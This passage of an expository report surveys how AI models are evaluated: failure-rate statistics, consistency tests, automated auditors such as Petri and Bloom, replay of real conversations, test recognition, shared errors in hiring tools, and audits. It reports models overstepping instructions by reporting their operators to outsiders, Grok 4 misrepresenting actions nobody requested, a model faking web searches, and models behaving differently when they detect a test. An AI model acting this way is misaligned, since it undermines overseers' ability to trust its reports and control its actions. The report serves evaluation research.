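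Even these figures assume that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 prompts with 100 variants each, variants of the same prompt will tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 480 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.6%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which is hard to achieve for the same reasons that it is hard to choose which uses to test. Finally, it assumes that the grader catches every failure, and if the grader catches only half, the bound doubles.

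### Changing one feature at a time

Evaluators can search for rare failures deliberately with CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed from software testing and published in 2020. An evaluator writes a template with gaps, and a program fills the gaps to produce many test inputs. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right output for each input, only how a change to the input should affect the output. The hiring studies described earlier used the same approach when they swapped names and removed qualifications.

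When a test built from a template changes only one feature, a failure is easy to diagnose. But the template can only reveal problems with features that its author thought to vary.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used families of variants to measure consistency. They wrote 136 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task has three close variants, with different names, a different order of clauses or a different layout, which makes 544 prompts. They ran 18 models six times on each prompt, then estimated the chance that a model would get 16 tries right in a row, four on each prompt in a family. If a model answered a prompt correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

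C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *c*. This is 1 if all six answers were right, but only 1/3 if five were. The score for a family is the product over its four prompts. One wrong answer out of 24 therefore leaves single-try accuracy at 96% and cuts the family's consistency score to 33%.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. Differences between models were also larger on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

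If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The best models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right. An integrator can reduce occasional errors by running the model several times and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't help with prompts that the model always gets wrong.

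Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail its close variants. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries, and the other three prompts accounted for 11 in total. Good results on one wording therefore don't reliably predict results on another wording of the same task. Results also vary with a model's settings. At the lowest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy fell by only three points, but its consistency fell from 92% to 74%. An integrator who chose the cheaper setting based on single-try accuracy would probably miss the drop in consistency.

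Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed, so their failure rates don't apply to everyday requests. The results also don't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people without calculators or other aids answered 91% of the original prompts correctly, which is below the best models' single-try accuracy. The researchers did not test people on the variants.

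### Models that audit other models

An evaluator can have one model invent test situations for another instead of writing every test. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" that describes a situation or behaviour to explore. An *auditor* model turns it into a scenario, writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If a conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can rewind it and try another approach. Afterwards, a *judge* model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying transcripts. Some auditors can also use tools for examining the target's internals.

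The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. In one set of scenarios, the target worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in its files. Several models tried to report the company to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the ocean. Few people would have thought to write a benchmark question for this behavior. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that models reported much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act.

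Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seed instructions. With two auditors and three judges, each target received 1,086 scores. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The average scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could provoke the behaviour at all, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. Petri can show that a failure exists, but it can't measure the rate *p* at which the failure will occur in use.

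*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one behaviour in depth. One model reads a description of the behaviour, a second devises scenarios that might bring it out, a third runs the conversations, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom then reports the share of conversations that score at least 7. To test the tool, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom detects the behaviours it looks for, although its rates come from invented scenarios.

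Later in 2026 Anthropic combined the two tools in Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs also offers an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside its production software, with its real instructions and tools. An integrator can use Dish to test the agent it is about to release, instead of the bare model.

### When the auditor or the judge gets it wrong

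A low score may mean that the target behaves well, or that the auditor didn't find the right way to provoke it. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the resources available to Petri's auditor while keeping the target models the same. Judges scored one of the behaviours they studied, cheating on impossible coding tasks, from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read records of the target's earlier benchmark runs, the average score for one pairing of auditor and target rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase across pairings also appeared when the auditor had only the abstract of the benchmark paper, so a good hint about what to look for mattered more than the records themselves.

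Giving the auditor a real codebase had the opposite effect. Scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, while the other two were already near the bottom of the scale. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had found no significant change in cheating when their auditor used real code, tools and instructions. Their target was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Slater and colleagues did not test, so both results may be right. A Petri score from only one set-up may reflect the auditor rather than the model being tested.

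Bloom's results also depend on which model runs the conversation. For one of the planted quirks, the altered and ordinary models scored about one point apart when GPT-5 ran the conversation and about six points apart when other models did.

Judges add their own errors. Gupta and colleagues compared eleven judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86, but the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. Slater and colleagues found only moderate agreement among their three judges, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

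For rare failures, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tested models as judges of human rights violations, found that Grok and Gemini missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. A judge of the first type makes a model look cleaner than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the results, and borrows a formula from epidemiology:

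true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 3% of transcripts, catches 20% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good transcripts. The true failure rate is then 10.5%, more than three times the flagged rate. When failures are very rare, false alarms become the main problem. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a failure, the same 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms to review for each real failure.

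### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/*n* bound uses only the fact that each test passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how close each test came to failing. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might refuse a request for instructions to make a dangerous chemical 9,999 times out of 10,000. The elicitation probability is then 0.0001, but an ordinary test would almost certainly record a pass.

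The method starts by estimating this probability, *p*, for every query in a test set. This takes either many runs per query or access to the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. The evaluator converts each *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

which is higher for more dangerous queries. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries with a score above *ψ*. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, the logarithm of this share should often be close to a straight line at the dangerous end:

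ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The evaluator fits *a*, which is negative, and *b* to the ten highest scores. The worst of *n* queries should have a score that about one query in *n* exceeds, so setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the forecast:

*ψ*ₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*  and  *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−*ψ*ₙ))

If we write the worst query's probability of causing a failure as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The factor is then three quarters, so the forecast is 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, for 10,000 queries and about 5% for a million. Even if the test set contains no failures, the developer should expect that, over a million queries, some user will find a request that causes the failure about one time in twenty.

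Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Across all their tests of the worst query, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole test set instead of its worst cases. Even a forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten can be enough to decide whether a developer needs to fix something before release.

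Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of unforeseen uses. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then forecast how likely the worst set was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action, such as one that increased its own power. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, Claude was answering multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

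The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same population as real ones, which may not hold when attackers adapt. The longest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, and a billion uses a day would require a much longer extrapolation. The fitted line also cannot predict a failure whose cause is absent from the test set. For example, near misses in conversations about road trips would give no warning about the model that behaved badly only in conversations connected with the sea.

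### Replaying real conversations

Recorded conversations are a good source of realistic test queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses them to test a new model. Software picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keeps each conversation up to that point and removes identifying details. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new types of misbehaviour, and grader models count the known types to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

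The study covered 20 types of misbehaviour in several versions of GPT-5. For types of banned content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave predicted it correctly in 7 of the 13. Such a stress test is meant to be hard, so it unsurprisingly predicts ordinary use less well.

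Replay did less well against a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this baseline on 11 of the 20 types but no better overall. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 types whose rates had changed substantially, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release.

The forecast was least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product, and little from changes in what people asked. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had a test for it, but Williams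 and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release.

The sample leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic, so it doesn't cover most products that other companies build on the model. A company that keeps its own records of such a product could replay those instead. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were surprisingly good for such old data, off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

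Replay is unlikely to catch the rarest failures. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Some failures will therefore be discovered only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find them from how users respond.

### When a model recognises the test

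All these methods treat behaviour in tests as evidence about behaviour in real use, but models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models classify transcripts as one or the other. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations.

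A model's ability to recognize a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested this by presenting the same 20 requests as part of a safety evaluation, as messages from a live user, or with no such context. One model, OLMo-3-Instruct, refused 59% of the time under evaluation and 48% with no context. It complied with harmful requests in 3.6% of responses under evaluation and 7.1% with a supposed live user, so a safety test would have measured only about half the rate of harmful compliance that users would encounter. But three other models refused 9 to 20 percentage points less often under evaluation than with a supposed live user.

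Burnat and Davidson used only twenty requests and small, open models. When they used a different grader, the result for OLMo kept its direction, but most of the differences between model families disappeared. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model working this out for itself.

Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that a note announcing an evaluation greatly reduced a measured bias in almost all the models tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

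Making tests more realistic may change what they measure. The changes in Petri 2.0 roughly halved how often Claude models mentioned being tested, but they also placed opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation, among more routine material, and some models then missed them. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running another 10,000 tests without a failure reduces uncertainty about its behaviour in tests but not in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

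## Errors shared by every application built on the same model

Benchmarks, automated audits and replayed conversations measure how often a model or product fails, but not whether it fails the same people as other products do. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if the other employers use the same model and it repeats the mistake.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture* to describe many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to systems that share parts, such as training data or an underlying model. It uses *systemic failure* for cases where every system a person deals with fails that person.

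### Counting the people whom every system fails

Bommasani and colleagues measure systemic failure by comparing how often it happens with how often it would happen by chance. For *k* systems with failure rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the measure is

*H* = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of these applicants, or 8 in every 1,000. If all three use one model in the same way, they will reject the same 200 in every 1,000, and *H* is 20% divided by 0.8%, or 25. Each employer would measure a 20% error rate in both cases, so even careful audits of each employer separately could not show whether 8 or 200 applicants in every 1,000 are rejected by all three.

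Dividing by the expected rate keeps a set of inaccurate systems from looking more uniform just because it fails more people. But *H* is hard to interpret without the raw share of people whom every system fails. If three systems each fail 5% of people, an *H* of 25 means that all three fail only about 0.3% of people, while complete overlap would give an *H* of 400.

Comparing systems two at a time can also miss shared errors. Suppose that, among three employers, any two both wrongly reject 4% of applicants, as they would if their errors were independent. The share that all three wrongly reject could still be anything from zero to 4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the same problem arises for any group of three or more models. In its example, 67 recent models were all wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every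 pair predicted 2.3%. Some of the 17 may be grading faults, since an automatic grader that rejects a correct answer for its format could reject it from every model.

The answer format had a large effect on joint failure. Chen gave a set of models the same 79 science questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten such questions. With many models, at least one will usually pick the right option by luck, so a multiple-choice test can hide a weakness they all share.

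### Do shared parts cause shared failures?

Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of sharing training data. They used German credit records and American census data, with two or three prediction tasks for each, such as whether a person has a job or health insurance. They compared training the models for all the tasks on the same people with training each model on different people from the same population. Sharing generally raised *H*, with several exceptions, while the models' error rates stayed almost the same. In the census data, *H* was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it was close to 1, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of the overlap.

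Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe one way this can happen. A training sample may include nobody from a rare group of qualified applicants. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, the chance of this is 37% with 1,000 examples and 0.7% with 5,000. Every model trained on such a sample may reject all the group's members and still have high overall accuracy. Retraining on the same sample doesn't help, because it contains no information about the group.

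Sharing a model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained programs to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They built some on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and trained others from scratch. They expected the programs built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often than those trained from scratch, but found the opposite. They suggest that the programs trained from scratch had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

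With both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, failures overlapped more when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the unchanged model's output than when they fine-tuned the whole model. But a third method, which changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters, produced about as little overlap as full fine-tuning. The number of parameters that two applications share is therefore a poor guide to how many failures they share. The language experiments could compare failures only for groups, not for individuals, because the texts for each task came from different people.

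These models are small and old, and the experiments did not test changing only the instructions, as many integrators now do. That approach leaves every weight unchanged, so it may behave more like the first method, but this would need to be tested. Two products that share a model can still fail different people, and finding out whether they do requires testing both.

### A more accurate ranking that makes hiring worse

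Monoculture can also harm employers, even if the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same set of candidates. Each firm can use its own reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms pick in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

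Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a reviewer and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, putting the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a reviewer. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
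|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They then average 1.236 each, slightly less than the 1.241 they would get if both kept their own reviewers. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her. This happens 12.7% of the time, while two separate reviewers miss her 11.6% of the time.

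Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists, however accurate the reviewers are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one must be better on average than that ranking's second candidate. Second, the firm that picks second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model, the type of ranking error in the example, always meets both conditions. Under another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and certain kinds of noise, a firm can even do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

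The losses are usually small. One example has a loss of about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the reviewers, both firms gain from sharing it. The result is mainly a warning about tests by single employers. An employer that compared the algorithm with its own reviewer would correctly find that the algorithm was better, but the comparison would not show the loss that comes from everyone using it.

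### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers that buy from different developers may still get models that make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where questions had more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

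Other kinds of question give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' errors on numerical estimates correlate at about 0.65, and the correlation is not clearly higher between models from the same family.

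Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 models and 60 real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with one model but still far more than with independent choices. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

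That last possibility is a problem for all these measurements. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two unrelated models will tend to fail together if some questions are harder than others. Similarly, unrelated hiring programs will tend to wrongly reject the same applicants if some applicants are harder to assess than others. Suppose 80% of qualified applicants have conventional résumés and 20% have unusual ones, and each employer's program wrongly rejects 5% of the first group and 80% of the second. Each program's overall error rate is still 20%.

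| Three employers, each wrongly rejecting 20% | Rejected by all three | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, all applicants equally hard to judge | 0.8% | 1 |
| Separate programs, some applicants harder to judge | 10.2% | 12.8 |
| One shared model | 20% | 25 |

When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement in the leaderboard data disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a quirk shared by all the models can be mistaken for a hard question. OpenAI's models appeared almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, and the correlation emerged as the researchers added other developers' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show whether shared quirks or hard questions explain the agreement. An applicant with an unusual résumé is shut out in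 either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Switching to another model helps if the fault is a quirk of the shared one, but does little if her résumé is hard for every available model to judge.

### Which applicants nearly every model rejects

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied which job candidates are excluded when models agree. They tested ten open models from ten developers, each before and after post-training. They generated realistic vacancies and pairs of candidates for 76 occupations, and asked each model which candidate to call for an interview. One candidate in each pair had a name and graduation date that signalled one of eight combinations of race, sex and age. They repeated every comparison 20 times, and counted this candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

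The share of candidates rejected by every model rose from 5.6% with the original models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If each model had independently rejected half the candidates, the figure would have been about 1%. Much of the increase may reflect better assessment of candidates, because the post-trained models' decisions depended more on how well a candidate's skills and experience matched the job. With demographic signals averaged out, the correlation between models' decisions rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

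Age accounted for most of the difference between groups. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Post-training shifted eight of the ten models against older candidates, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all ten. Testing each model separately would detect that shift, but not how often it leads almost all the models to reject the same person.

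Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made exclusion more unequal. This is true in percentage points, as the range across the eight groups widened from 2.9–8.3% to 12.2–21.7%, but relative inequality fell. The worst-off group was almost three times as likely to be excluded as the best-off group before post-training, and less than twice as likely afterwards. The study is good evidence that models from different developers can acquire the same bias. However, it tested fairly small models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, on short structured profiles instead of full résumés, so its exclusion rates don't apply directly to real employers.

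### Limits and benefits of sharing

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger of exclusion is exaggerated. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Monoculture can change which candidate is left out, but not how many are. The hiring simulations count people whom firms or models pass over at screening, so they don't show that monoculture would raise unemployment.

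This is a good reply about jobs, but it doesn't apply where one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. If three health apps use a model that gives bad advice in Hausa, a Hausa speaker who tries all three is worse off, and nobody gains from it. *H* is most informative for these uses. In hiring, testers should pay more attention to who gets excluded than to the total.

Some applicants can benefit from monoculture. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm had one job to fill and applicants chose among their offers. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, but about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore gives less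 of an advantage to people with the time to apply everywhere.

When people make the final decision, a model's biases also don't necessarily affect it. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but this was because both tended towards the eventual outcome. After Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence (p = 0.36).

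Spiro's study is weak evidence that bias does not spread from models to people, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models, so they have little reason to copy the models' predictions. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. The study also took the models' predictions from later systems that forecasters could not yet have consulted. A recruiter with 500 applications to read may defer to a model far more readily than these forecasters would.

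Sharing a model also makes some faults easier to fix. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm than when they result from many interacting algorithms. If a developer corrects a bias against older applicants in a shared model, every product that uses the updated version can benefit. Products that run an older version or a downloaded copy will keep the bias until someone replaces the model. An update that introduces a new fault can spread just as quickly as a correction.

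A shared system can also draw on many sources of information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates. A shared ranking based on the average of every firm's estimates led to better hires than separate rankings did, and separate rankings led to better hires than a shared ranking based on a single estimate. Competitors may not want to pool their data, though, and maintaining many estimates costs more than buying one.

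### Testing the same cases across applications

To find failures that products share, evaluators have to put the same cases through several products. For screening software, they could write 1,000 applications from clearly qualified candidates, submit each one to every product in its normal set-up, and record which products reject it. They should then report each product's error rate, the number of candidates rejected by every product, and the number expected if the products erred independently, both overall and by group. If three products each reject 20% and err independently, about 8 candidates should be rejected by all three, give or take 3, so 30 would be clear evidence of overlap beyond chance.

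To find out whether the shared model was the cause, the evaluators could add products built on other models to the test. If the same candidates fail in all the products that share a model but pass in the others, the model is the likely source. The evaluators could also ask experienced recruiters to judge the applications, to help identify those that are hard for anyone to judge. Jo and colleagues caution that a human baseline depends on which people the evaluators choose.

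Bommasani and colleagues point out that this kind of measurement requires no access to a model's internals. With real applicants, the main obstacle is privacy, because someone has to link each person's results across several companies. Comparing results by group avoids this but can miss individuals whom every system fails, as it did in their census experiments. Invented applicants avoid both problems, although they may not resemble real ones.

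Much of the data needed to measure shared errors already exists for models, as opposed to products. Leaderboards test every model on the same questions, and Kim and colleagues urge the organisations that run them to track correlated errors as well as individual scores. Bone and colleagues want regulators to use standard bias audits that can be compared across firms, since no single firm can tell from its own results which errors it shares with others.

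### Reporting a flaw to everyone who shares it

A fault that an integrator finds in its own product may also exist in many others built on the same model. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal by 34 authors for handling such faults. They say flaws often transfer between similar systems, but many researchers don't report what they find, or report it to just one developer. Some fear legal action, and others don't know whom to tell.

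The proposal borrows from software security. A person who finds a flaw would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, and any policy it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, the person should also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then send the report to everyone affected, including data providers, model developers and the companies that build products.

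Suppose an integrator discovers that its screening product marks down applicants who graduated before 2000. It can repeat the test on the model without its own instructions. If the bias disappears, those instructions may be the cause, and other products may be safe. But the bias might also depend on a cue that the instructions share with other hiring products, much as some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. A useful report would describe the conditions that trigger the bias, so that other integrators can test for it in their own products. They would also need to retest after the developer's repair, since the bias may remain in some contexts.

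Reporting a flaw widely is risky when attackers can exploit it. Longpre and Appel warn that disclosing a flaw before it has been repaired is riskier if it affects many systems. A coordinator could tell the affected companies first and delay publication, but it would need to know who they are, and companies often build general-purpose models into their products without telling the public. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that if several products keep failing the same people, that pattern could justify requiring their makers to disclose which parts they share.

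## What an audit examines: the model, the application or the chain between them

Suppose a city council wants to know whether the screening software that local employers use is fair to older applicants. It could have auditors examine the company that trained the underlying model, test the model itself, or test the finished product. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) calls these governance, model and application audits, and argues that general-purpose models need all three.

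### Three kinds of audit

A *governance audit* examines the organisation that develops the model. The auditors check whether the developer's procedures can catch the risks that general-purpose models pose, assemble a record of how the developer built and tested the model, and establish who is responsible for what. Their full report goes to the developer's management and usually stays private, though they can prepare parts of it for regulators and firms that build on the model. The auditors can find out whether the developer tested for age bias and whether anyone had the authority to delay a release, but they can't show that the model is unbiased, because even a careful developer can release a biased model.

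A *model audit* tests the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing characteristics that matter socially, can be measured with existing methods, and affect downstream applications in a predictable way. They suggest performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness. Some of these affect applications much more predictably than others. If a model has memorised someone's social security number, that number is in the weights of every product built on it, and an auditor can estimate how easily an attacker could extract it. Truthfulness carries over less reliably. One test they suggest, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions from 38 fields, but they concede that a model that scores well may not be truthful in a specialised field.

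An *application audit* tests a product's intended function, its compliance with the law and its effects over time. It is the only one of the three kinds of audit that can show what happens to applicants. The auditor can often check the product against existing rules for hiring or medicine, while a model auditor mostly has to look for risks without such rules. But the result applies to only one product, and an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs may not be able to tell whether a bias comes from the model or from the integrator's instructions.

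Mökander and colleagues leave out governance audits of the firms that build applications, because there are so many of these firms that auditing them would be hard. Under their proposal, nobody would examine how those firms make decisions, such as whether a recruiter may overrule the software. They also want auditors to be independent of the developer but work with it to reduce risks. An auditor who helped design a safeguard has a reason to judge it favourably, and Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt the independence of such audits.

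### One model with two scores

A tester always has to run a model inside some software, so a model audit does not examine a single, well-defined thing. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this benchmark, but only in a special set-up. In the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the benchmark's operator, that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

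*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives more detailed results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard set-up, the model decides which notes to carry forward during a game. The adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
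| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard set-up and by about 3 in the adapted one, so an auditor's warning to integrators against the low setting would hold only in the standard set-up. An earlier model showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the same two features switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

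ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the standard set-up to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapted one to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. An integrator should use the score from the set-up closest to its own product. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous should use the higher score, because a determined user will look for the best set-up.

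### The argument for regulating uses

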